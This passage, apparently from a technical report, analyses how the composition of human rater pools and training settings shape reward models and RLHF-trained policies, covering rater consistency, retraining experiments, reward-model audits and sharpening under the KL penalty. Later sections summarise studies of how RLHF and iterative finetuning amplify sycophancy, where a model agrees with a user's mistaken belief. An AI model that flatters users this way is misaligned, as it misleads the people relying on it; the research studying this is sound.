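inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected among the same number of that rater's scores chosen at random.

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across themes. The rater may have scored carelessly, or may have carefully distinguished between mild and serious prompts within the same theme.

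The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore make the pool stricter, raising the average score by about half the gap, or 6.6 points, if both halves had rated the same prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated majority votes among five raters. The majority's verdict changed on 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half of the rater pool, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. These results don't show which half was right, and the paper leaves open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

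If a developer drops the inconsistent raters, a demographic audit probably won't detect the resulting shift in the pool's opinions. Age, race, education, politics and the other characteristics that Ghafouri and colleagues tested explained little or none of the differences in consistency, so the pool's demographics might stay almost the same. Before dropping any raters, the developer should compare their labels with those of the raters who would stay.

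Removing uninformative items is often safer than removing people. In the strict PRISM test, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, came from raters who had no real preference. Leaving greetings out of the dataset removes that noise and keeps every rater in the pool. Deliberately repeating some items is cheap. At $0.50 a label, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label task costs $250.

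### Shared working conditions

Working conditions can also make different raters' labels correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained stress or distressing material might lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance. Raters at the same vendor may share schedules, rules and content, so their preferences could shift in the same direction.

Their audit framework applies the clustering formula to groups of raters instead of groups of labels. In their example, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 supply one label each, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 labels contain about as much information as 48 independent ones. Separately, they suppose that raters make 20% of labels under strain, and that strain raises the probability of choosing the reassuring answer by 15 percentage points.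 The pool's average then shifts by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, turning an even split into 53 to 47. The correlation affects how precisely a developer can estimate this shift, but not its size.

Nobody has measured the correlation among raters, the share of labels they make under strain, or the size of the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose values for these, and for the cluster size, to illustrate the calculation. Most of the evidence that such work causes distress comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less is about people who compare chatbot answers.

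The correlation could matter even if it is far below 0.1. Lee (2026) calculates in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that reliably detecting a 55-to-45 preference takes 1,051 independent judgments. If every pair of judgments in a dataset had a correlation of 0.001, the effective sample size could never exceed 1,000, so no number of judgments would be enough. Lee found almost no clustering by prompt in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, but did not test for clustering by rater.

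A developer with rater identities and timestamps could look for the effects of shared working conditions. If Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right, labels should drift during long sessions, and labels from raters who work under the same conditions should drift together. Stable labels, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, would be evidence against their hypothesis. Testing the reward model on held-out labels wouldn't reveal these effects if those labels came from the same raters under the same conditions.

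## Testing whether the pool's composition changes the preference model

In the two-group example, a pool that is 70% A moves the share of labels favouring y from 0.50 to 0.58. A trained preference model may not reproduce that difference, because it starts as a copy of a language model that already has biases, it generalises from thousands of other prompts, and two training runs on the same labels give different results. Measuring the pool's effect therefore requires training models on labels from different pools of raters and comparing them.

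### The retraining test

A developer would ask pools with different mixes of raters to judge the same pairs of answers to the same prompts, under the same instructions. It would then train a preference model on each pool's labels, starting from the same base language model and using the same settings each time, and compare the resulting models on new prompts. In the example, one pool would have 140 members of group A and 60 of group B, and the other would have 100 of each. If training reproduced the vote shares exactly, the reward gap between y and y′ would be 0.32 with the unbalanced pool and 0 with the balanced one.

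The pools should work at the same time, because two pools that worked months apart might differ through "labeler drift" alone. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes this drift as a gradual change in raters' criteria as they gain experience and new people join. To detect it, the researchers included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. If raters began to favour one kind of summary more often than before, their preferences had probably changed.

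The raters who judge the finished models should come from both groups and should not have supplied any training labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, since good results would show only that training had fitted the model to their choices.

The developer also needs to know how much the models would differ if the raters stayed the same. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and compared their scores for the same answers on a scale from 1 to 20. The median variance in the preferred answer's score ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts, a standard deviation of about two points. Some of this variation is harmless because only the gap between two answers' rewards matters. But the gap between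 the preferred and rejected answers also varied, with an average variance of 2.37 on chat prompts and 0.09 on reasoning prompts.

Suppose the gap between y and y′ varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 when a model is retrained on the same labels. If the developer trains one model per pool, the difference between the two gaps has a standard deviation of 0.42, which is larger than the 0.32 that the test is meant to detect. With ten models per pool, the standard error of the difference between the pools' average gaps falls to 0.13, and a difference of 0.32 would probably be detectable. Training ten models takes less compute if, as in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), the base model is frozen and only the final scoring layer is trained each time. This method misses any variation that would come from training the rest of the network, so it probably makes training look more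 repeatable than it is.

Reward models with the same accuracy can have quite different preferences, so accuracy is a poor basis for comparing them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of a language model, which means they trained each one to predict text. The versions differed only in the random numbers behind their starting parameters and sample of text. The researchers then made five reward models from each version. On a helpfulness dataset, the 25 largest reward models had an average accuracy of 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different favourite among 16 answers more than half the time. A developer who compared only accuracy could therefore miss most of the effect of changing the raters. To avoid mistaking ordinary noise for an effect of the raters, a developer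 comparing favourites would also need to know how often they differ when the raters stay the same.

### Resampling by rater and by referral chain

Two pools with exactly the planned shares of A and B can still produce different labels because they contain different individuals. Retraining on the same labels doesn't capture this variation. When every rater compares y and y′ once, the difference in vote share between two pools of 200 has a standard error of about 0.05, while the true difference is only 0.08. Using more pairs helps, but less than it would if each pair had different raters.

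The usual way to estimate this kind of variation is the bootstrap. The developer draws a new dataset at random from the existing one, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The developer then retrains the model and repeats the process many times. If the items are single comparisons, this method ignores the clustering of labels by rater, and the intervals in the earlier example of 200 raters labelling 50 pairs each would be about 2.8 times too narrow. Drawing raters instead, each with all of their labels, avoids this.

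If raters recruited one another, the developer should draw whole referral chains, choosing seeds at random and including everyone descended from each one. This works only with a good number of chains. If the pool grew from one seed, every redrawn pool would be identical to the original, even though another seed might have produced a different pool.

No published study appears to combine all of these steps. Researchers have simulated rater pools and planted known biases in labels, which gives them full control over the pool's makeup but little information about how much real groups differ. A few experiments have changed the real raters, or at least split them into groups.

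### Experiments that change the raters

OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT's reward model had learned the quirks of particular contractors. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the researchers split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. The models predicted the choices of held-out raters 69.6% of the time (± 0.9 points), compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. The 2.8-point drop is small, though larger than the training noise that Eisenstein and colleagues measured.

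This is good evidence that the reward model hadn't memorised individual raters, but almost no evidence about the effect of the pool's make-up, because the held-out raters came through the same vendors and screening as everyone else. In the two-group example, a reward model that learns from a pool that is 70% A will favour y. If the held-out raters are also 70% A, it will agree with 58% of their labels, which is also the best it could have done on the raters it learned from. It would agree with 30% of the labels from members of B.

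OpenAI's second group of raters, who hadn't taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to the older models at about the same rate as the training raters. That comes closer to a test of composition, but these raters came from the same vendors and were judging finished models. Most of the comparisons were also between answers from models that OpenAI had trained on demonstrations written by the original contractors, so both answers could have reflected any taste those contractors shared.

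The published experiment closest to the retraining test is in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with the same number of ratings from each of the two groups being compared. They did this with seven base models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

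| Labels compared | Quality measured | Difference between the trained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women minus men | Toxicity, from 0 to 1 | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Share of emotionally aware answers | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Share of emotionally aware answers | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and in each case the group that had judged the original answers more leniently produced the models that scored worse. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of rating an answer as more emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. The models were scored by GPT-4o-mini. Its scores matched human experts' judgments on 85% of a sample of 50 answers, but that doesn't show that conservatives would prefer the models trained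 on liberals' ratings.

The significance tests also leave out an important source of error, the choice of raters. Ali and colleagues pooled the results across seven base models, so no single base model explains them, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same people. Only 138 participants were Black, and if they happened to be unusual, that would have affected every model. Resampling by rater would have shown how much this matters. The Black and White raters also saw partly different answers. Each person was given five answers drawn at random, so a sample of White raters of equal size would have seen only about a third of the answers that the Black raters saw. Ali and colleagues report no repeated training runs on the same ratings, so part of each difference may be training noise, though noise wouldn't usually produce differences in the same direction in most base models.

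How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who supplied them. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the original models, while training on only the majority rating for each answer reduced it by 0.158. The 0.084 difference is more than twice the difference between training on women's labels and training on men's. Averaging also left one rating per answer but reduced toxicity by 0.229, so having fewer labels doesn't fully explain the majority version's weaker result.

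AI raters make it easy to compare labels on the same items. *EditScore* (2025), a paper on reward models for image editing, had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 label identical data, then trained a reward model on each set of labels and an image-editing policy with each reward model. GPT-5 labelled more accurately (75.5% against 70.5%), but the policy trained using GPT-4.1's labels scored slightly higher, whether GPT-4.1 did the scoring (6.38 against 6.29) or GPT-5 did (5.83 against 5.77). *EditScore* attributes this to GPT-4.1's scores being more spread out, which gave the policy a clearer signal. The differences are about 1%, with only one policy per labeller, so they may not replicate. If the explanation is right, a group of people could change a model just by using more of the rating scale, without having different tastes. A retraining test should therefore compare the spread of each pool's ratings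 as well as their average.

### Audits of finished reward models

Most of the evidence comes from studies that compare existing models' judgements with those of different groups of people. This is much easier than training new models, but it doesn't establish what causes any resemblance.

PRISM is useful for such audits because it records its raters' age, education, religion, region and other characteristics. Comparing groups' ratings can show whether a different pool would supply different labels, but not how different the resulting preference model would be.

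*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares seven open reward models with the opinions of demographic groups. For each survey question, Elle had the reward model score every possible reply, converted the scores into percentages and measured how close these were to the percentages of people who gave each reply. An alignment of 1 means an exact match. On PRISM, the reward models' alignment with the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group it was compared with.

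The order of the groups was more stable. Across 493 questions from Pew surveys, the seven reward models ranked 60 groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. The rankings were most alike for income groups (0.91) and almost unrelated for US citizens and non-citizens (0.05).

I doubt this describes the raters, because I would not expect a pool of typical crowdworkers to look like that.

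The measure has quirks that could produce the pattern by themselves. Doubling all of a model's rewards keeps its preferences in the same order but raises the favourite's percentage, which changes the alignment score. A group whose members are evenly divided on many questions will also look close to any reward model with weak preferences. The seven models also differ in base model, labels and size all at once, and three come from a single project, OpenAssistant. Similar raters could explain why the groups fall in the same order across models, but so could similar pretraining text.

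Image reward models raise the same difficulty. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used them to improve pictures from image generators. Without changing the generator, their method adjusts the random noise from which it starts a picture, step by step, to raise the reward. With PickScore, which was trained on people's choices between images, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexualised rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. With ImageReward and HPS, which also learned from human judgements, more than 80% of pictures of Black people were classified as White after this adjustment, although the prompts didn't mention race.

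Some of this bias may come from human raters. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found uneven gender and racial preferences in the datasets behind HPS and PickScore. They also tested CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, not on raters' preferences. Optimising for CLIP's score changed the apparent gender of female subjects to male more than 26% of the time, compared with 39% for ImageReward, and CLIP generally ranked photographs of Black people below those of other groups. Since PickScore and HPS both began as versions of CLIP, they could have been biased before they were trained on any human choices. Retraining them from CLIP on labels from different pools would show how much the raters added.

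Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, go further and argue that recruiting more raters from a group may not help. They had four language models from the Llama and Qwen families label offensive or hateful posts, and picked out the cases where a model chose a label that no human had chosen. They built a numerical profile from the model's uncertainty in those cases and compared it with similar profiles of human raters. They then calculated what share of each demographic group was among the quarter of raters closest to the model. If group made no difference, each share would be about 25%.

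Men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa were the largest of the ten groups, with 169 raters, but only about 21.5% of them were among the quarter of raters closest to the model's profile when that profile came from three other datasets. Women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania had the highest share, about 29%. Lai and colleagues conclude that having more raters from a group isn't enough to align the model with that group, and suspect that pretraining is the cause.

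The study can't support the conclusion about headcount, because the models never learned from these raters' labels, so the group's size in the dataset couldn't have affected them. The gap is also small, about 36 men instead of 42. For a group of 169, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points, so chance alone would often produce a shortfall of 3.5 points. Lai and colleagues report that the real similarity scores differed significantly from randomised ones, and that the four models gave nearly identical results. But all four results involve the same 169 men, so they aren't independent confirmations. When the profile came from the same dataset as the raters, the pattern changed from model to model, and for one Llama model these men were above 25%.

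### What reward models inherit from pretraining

The suspicion about pretraining is much better supported. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every entry in their vocabularies as a reply. Earlier work had found that a reward model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one based on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

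Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, the models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively higher, while the models built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words, including in versions that had only been pretrained.

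They then reversed the retraining test, keeping the labels the same and changing the base model. They trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma on the same 77,000 comparisons with identical settings. The gap between the models was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. They also trained on a second dataset in several sizes. The final gap was smaller with more comparisons, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000. The 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's early core dataset would fall well short of that.

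When the researchers added a third family of base models, Qwen, even 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap. Two reward models from another team still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too. The experiment covers one-word replies and mainly one contrast in values. Within those limits, it shows that two developers could buy the same labels from the same raters and end up with reward models that favour different things.

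It doesn't show that raters are unimportant, since the raters never changed. To compare the two causes, a developer would have to vary both in one experiment. Suppose the reward gaps between y and y′ came out like this:

| | Pool that is 70% A | Balanced pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model 1 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Base model 2 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Changing the pool (across a row) changes the gap by 0.32 with either base model, and changing the base model (down a column) changes it by 0.20 with either pool. Someone who audited only the top-left model would find a gap of 0.42 but couldn't tell how much of it came from each cause. Elle is in this position, as are Abdel Magid and colleagues. Ali and colleagues varied both the pool and the base model, so it is hard to attribute the differences they found between groups to the base model, but they didn't set out to measure which cause was larger.

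Varying the number of labels is another way to tell the causes apart. With more labels, the difference between base models should shrink, as it did for Llama and Gemma, while the difference between pools should settle near 0.32.

The candidate answers are a third possible cause. If both answers to every prompt share some trait, no pool's ratings can show whether its members like that trait, and the reward model's scores for it elsewhere may depend on the base model's biases. Ali and colleagues partly avoided this by having an uncensored model answer from several perspectives, including those of a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy and an empathetic person, which gave their raters a lot to disagree about. If the answers had been blander, models trained on the same people's ratings might have been more similar. A developer could test this by having the same pools rate a second set of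 answers to the same prompts.

### Where composition matters little

An unbalanced pool doesn't skew the average rating if its groups agree, and on many questions they seem to. Ali and colleagues found no significant difference between American and German raters on any of the five qualities. Gender, politics and ethnicity didn't significantly affect ratings of helpfulness, though people in their fifties gave lower ones. Politics and ethnicity didn't significantly affect ratings of toxicity either. These results come from one set of gender-related prompts, and some groups were small, so the study could have missed modest differences.

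The effects of training were just as specific to the quality being rated. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' or White participants' ratings of emotional awareness didn't differ significantly in toxicity from their counterparts. A developer therefore can't assume that a pool that skews one quality will skew the others.

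General knowledge hardly changed. Ali and colleagues gave every model 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Averaged over the seven base models, training on liberals' ratings led to scores 0.1 points lower than training on conservatives' ratings. The difference was 0.2 points between White and Black participants' ratings, and 0.8 points between women's and men's. For individual base models, the differences reached three points in either direction, which looks more like noise than an effect of the raters.

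The pool's composition and chance probably both affect the preference model less on reasoning prompts than on chat. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, the ten identically trained reward models differed far less on reasoning prompts. But composition includes raters' knowledge as well as their demographics, and knowledge can matter more on questions with correct answers.

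## How training turns a skewed pool into more skewed behaviour

In the two-group example, a pool that is 70% A raises the share of labels favouring y from 50% to 58%. With settings that developers commonly use, training would amplify this modest shift, and the trained model would give y about 96% of the time rather than 58%.

### From the vote share to the policy

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out how the two are related. Suppose a share p of raters prefers y to y′. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits this share exactly satisfies

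p = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = e^(r(y)) / (e^(r(y)) + e^(r(y′))).

Call the denominator S. Then e^(r(y)) = p × S, and e^(r(y′)) = (1 − p) × S.

The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Since e^(r/β) is e^r raised to the power 1/β, the two answers have these weights:

y: starting probability × p^(1/β) × S^(1/β)

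y′: starting probability × (1 − p)^(1/β) × S^(1/β)

The factor S^(1/β) is the same for both, so it cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Each answer's weight is then its starting probability times its vote share to the power 1/β. Dividing the first weight by the second gives

final odds of y = starting odds of y × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

DPO has the same optimal policy, so the result applies to it as well.

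In the example, p / (1 − p) is 0.58 / 0.42 = 1.38. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, and 1.38¹⁰ is about 25. If the starting model gave the two answers equal probability, the trained policy gives y about 25 times for every y′, or 96% of the time. The table shows the results for other values of β, and for the pool that was 53% A when people referred their own group only 70% of the time.

| β | Balanced pool (vote share 0.50) | 53% A (0.512) | 70% A (0.58) |
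| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 62% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 99% | over 99.99% |

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which covers the last two rows.

### Composition and sharpening

The pool's composition moves the log-odds from 0 (50%) to 0.32, and training then multiplies them by 1/β, to 3.2 (96%). With a balanced pool, the log-odds would be 0 before training, and multiplying them by 1/β would leave the policy at 50%.

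A representative pool doesn't prevent sharpening. If 58% of the population preferred y and the pool matched the population perfectly, the policy would still give y 96% of the time and would rarely express the view of the other 42%.

A skewed pool therefore does the most damage when the population is almost evenly split. Near an even split, each percentage point of error in the vote share moves the policy by about 1/β points, or ten points at β = 0.1. If 80% of the population preferred y and the pool raised that to 88%, the policy would barely change, because it would give y more than 99.99% of the time in either case. But if members of A preferred y with probability 0.66 and members of B with probability 0.26, the population's share could be 0.46 and the pool's 0.54. That error would turn y from the minority choice into the majority one, and the policy would give y 83% of the time instead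 of 17%.

Sharpening also enlarges random error. With 100 independent labels from a balanced pool, the vote share has a standard error of five percentage points. A 55% share for y could easily arise by chance, yet the resulting policy would give y 88% of the time.

### How far trained models fit the formula

The derivation assumes that the reward model fits the vote share exactly. Real reward models don't, partly because they keep some preferences from the language models they were built from, as Christian and colleagues showed. They also rarely have a vote share to fit. When a dataset holds only one label for a pair, the recorded share is 100% or 0%, and an exact fit would require an infinite reward gap. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes this as a known weakness of DPO. Its KL constraint holds only at the optimum and doesn't restrain the policy on the way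 there, so DPO can overfit one-sided labels. The policy may then become even more lopsided than the formula predicts from the raters' true vote share. A later method, Identity Preference Optimization, instead aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected answers.

The second assumption is that training reaches the optimal policy, but developers often stop well before that. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists strong KL penalties, early stopping and sampling settings among the usual ways to keep a policy from collapsing onto a few answers, but adds that collapse persists even with careful tuning. DPO can also miss the optimum because it learns from a fixed set of answers. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimum only if that set covers whatever any policy might write, whereas reinforcement learning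 generates new answers during training and needs much less coverage.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates concentration caused by imperfect fitting and training from concentration built into the objective. More data can reduce only the first kind. The paper doesn't measure either kind for preference training. It also notes that the optimum needn't be narrower than the range of human answers, because the optimum depends on the starting model as well as the reward. In the running example, a starting model that gave y only 5% of the time would give it 57% of the time after training, almost exactly the pool's share.

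The formula also extends to more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues prove that, if a single set of rewards explains all the raters' choices, p becomes the share of people who favour an answer over all the others. In their hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, four options receive 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the responses. At β = 0.1, with equal starting probabilities, the policy would choose the first option more than 99.99% of the time.

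Trained models show sharpening, though not on that scale. On two multiple-choice tests, Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO was overconfident, so its probabilities matched its accuracy less closely than the starting model's did. When they asked another DPO model for a hundred two-sentence stories about a doctor, it kept reusing the same name. But the models that Ali and colleagues trained on different groups' ratings differed by about five percentage points or less, compared with 46 in the example. Their study doesn't test the formula directly, because it doesn't report how evenly the groups divided on each pair of answers. Still, it suggests that the 96% figure shows which way training pushes a model but doesn't predict how far.

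### When a bias grows, shrinks or reverses

A policy can express the same preference in thousands of different answers, and their rewards vary for many other reasons. To predict what happens to a trait, one has to compare all the answers that have it with all those that don't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, did this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Their result for the optimal policy can be written in the same form as before:

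final odds of the trait = starting odds × (m₁ / m₀).

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's answers that have the trait, and m₀ is the average over those that lack it. Training makes the trait more common if m₁ is larger than m₀, and less common if it is smaller.

When β is high, training is gentle and favours the kind of answer with the higher average reward. When β is low, e^(r/β) grows so steeply with r that a few exceptional answers can outweigh all the rest and reverse the direction of the change. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1. Of the answers that correct the user, 99% earn 0, but 1% are so well written that they earn 2. At β = 1, training raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 72%. At β = 0.1, it lowers the rate to less than 1%, because the policy now mostly writes the rare, excellent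 corrections. An audit based only on average rewards would get the direction wrong at β = 0.1.

Amplification also depends on how often the trait appears in the starting model's answers. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification almost disappears if the starting model is already confident in its own answer, because its answers then vary too little for training to shift them much. This holds for gentle training, but stronger training can still amplify a rare trait. With the factor of 25 from the running example, a trait that appears in 1% of the starting model's answers would appear in 20% of the final ones.

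They also trace the reward back to the labels. Only comparisons between an answer with the trait and one without it can show which the raters favour, and the gap in average reward depends on the average log-odds of the answer with the trait winning. A trait can therefore win most of these comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so very gentle training would make it slightly less common. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) add that a trait can become more common even if raters don't favour it, provided it tends to accompany better answers.

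Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions to which someone had added a mistaken suggestion from the user. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, a difference that an overall average could easily conceal. The researchers used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting answers, so the reward models may have been responding partly to a more encouraging tone.

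Some raters may favour answers that agree with the user simply because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that this problem is worst when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, as Anthropic's early raters did. If they are right, a pool of raters in which a misconception is unusually common will reward that misconception, and using customers as raters could make the problem worse.

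### The case for sharpening

Sharpening is useful when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes, as Slocum and colleagues themselves note. If each rater has a 60% chance of picking the correct answer, a policy trained at β = 0.1 gives that answer 98% of the time, about as often as a majority of 101 voters would in Condorcet's jury theorem. A policy that copied the vote share would be wrong 40% of the time. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the Anthropic dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for much of their work, and much of that disagreement is thought to be random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people often score near-identical items differently, which also suggests that some disagreement is random.

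Sharpening can also make sense when the disagreement is real, if the developer wants to please as many people as possible with a single answer. Suppose 58% of users prefer y and the model can't tell who is asking. Always giving y satisfies 58% of them, while giving y 58% of the time and the other answer the rest of the time satisfies only 0.58² + 0.42² ≈ 51%.

Neither argument helps with a skewed pool. Sharpening removes random error around the pool's majority, but that majority may be wrong. In the case where 46% of the population and 54% of the pool prefer y, always giving y satisfies fewer people than always giving y′. The policy will also be equally lopsided whether the 58% came from one group with a slight preference or from two groups with opposite ones. Some random variation is worth keeping, too. Raters with no strong preference between two synonyms will split fairly evenly, but a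 small lean is enough for the policy to use one nearly all the time. Slocum and colleagues cite evidence that words typical of ChatGPT became far more common in academic papers after its release.

Developers also train models for conversations where there is no correct answer and many people will read the reply. If nearly everyone who asks about income inequality gets the same answer, the views of 45% of the people surveyed will rarely appear.

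### Soft Preference Learning

Raising β reduces sharpening, but it also ties the policy more closely to its starting model. At β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives y 58% of the time. If the starting model gave y only 10% of the time, training at β = 1 would raise this to 13%, however good the labels were.

Slocum and colleagues trace the difficulty to the KL penalty, which combines two quantities:

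KL(policy, starting model) = cross-entropy − entropy.

Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. Cross-entropy is high when the policy produces answers that were unlikely under the starting model. Standard training multiplies both by β. The researchers' alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy a coefficient of its own, α, and maximises

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy.

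The best policy then weights y by its starting probability raised to the power β/α, multiplied by p^(1/α). Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. Setting α to 1 removes the sharpening, but if β stays at 0.1, the starting model has little influence. With these settings, a model that gave y 10% of the time before training would give it 53% of the time afterwards.

The ratio α/β works like a temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more or less random. Ordinary temperature applies to each word as the model writes it, so a high value soon produces nonsense. The ratio α/β applies to whole answers and keeps them in the same order of probability. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the running example gives:

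| α | Temperature (α/β) | How often the policy gives y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 (standard training) | 96% |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 83% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 69% |
| 1 | 10 | 58% |

The last row is the pool's vote share, not the population's. Soft Preference Learning removes the sharpening but uses no data from people outside the pool, so an error of eight points remains when the pool is 70% A. Getting to 50% requires correcting the pool.

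In experiments with a language model of 7 billion parameters, the researchers generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured their quality and variety. At a given level of quality, Soft Preference Learning produced more varied answers than DPO with ordinary temperature on all nine combinations of measures, and it beat every sampling method they tried on six of the nine. The researchers also had models respond 32 times to each of 60 political statements. With a temperature of 2, Soft Preference Learning produced a wider range of opinions than standard DPO. DPO at an ordinary temperature of 1.4 produced a similar range, but its text became incoherent. These tests show that the answers vary more, but they don't confirm the theory's prediction that views will appear in the same proportions as among the raters.

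The method also reduces accuracy. On easy problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, DPO was right on the first attempt 34% of the time, compared with 24% for Soft Preference Learning at a temperature of 1.1 and 22% at 1.2. Variety did help on hard problems when the model had many attempts. With 128 tries, the share of hard GSM8K problems solved at least once rose from 49% to 58% at a temperature of 1.1, but fell to 43% at 1.2. In conversation tests at temperatures up to 11, answers rarely became nonsense but did get worse. The researchers recommend a setting somewhere between standard training and full proportionality. The temperature of 10 needed to reproduce the pool's 58% is close to the top of the range they tested, so a developer would probably have to accept some sharpening.

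### Training in repeated rounds

Developers often train a model in several rounds, and the result of one round affects the next. Suppose the same pool judges y and y′ again, and training continues from the policy that already gives y 96% of the time. The second round multiplies the odds of y by 25 again, so the policy now gives y 99.8% of the time. If the developer instead trains the original model on the new labels, the policy gives y 96% of the time, as before.

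A model can also supply the preferences itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model that gives higher rewards to answers it is already more likely to produce, so each round makes those answers likelier still. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would raise the odds of one answer over another to the eleventh power in one round. A model that gave one of two possible answers 58% of the time would then give it 97% of the time, without any new human judgement. This helps if the likelier answer is correct, but it also strengthens any preference the model picked up from a skewed pool.

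Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, 2026) tested whether such feedback makes traits grow in real models. They gave language models a trait such as superstitious optimism or sycophancy, had each model generate training data for the next, and counted a trait as amplified if it later rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. When the models only learned to imitate the generated text, traits mostly persisted or faded. Only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents showed amplification, and small changes in the amount of data could make it disappear.

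DPO gave a different result. In each cycle, the researchers took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as though users always liked the newest version best. Traits reliably grew when training continued from the latest model, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the original model.

Restarting helps more than one would expect from the formula alone. At the exact optimum, DPO on these pairs would multiply the model's lean, measured in log-odds relative to the original model, by 1/β in every cycle, even with restarts. At β = 0.1, one of the values the researchers used, that is a tenfold increase. Most likely, each cycle of training stopped far short of the optimum. Consistent with this, the one restarted setup in which the lean grew combined a large dataset with a learning rate that never decreased, and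 the growth ended after the second cycle.

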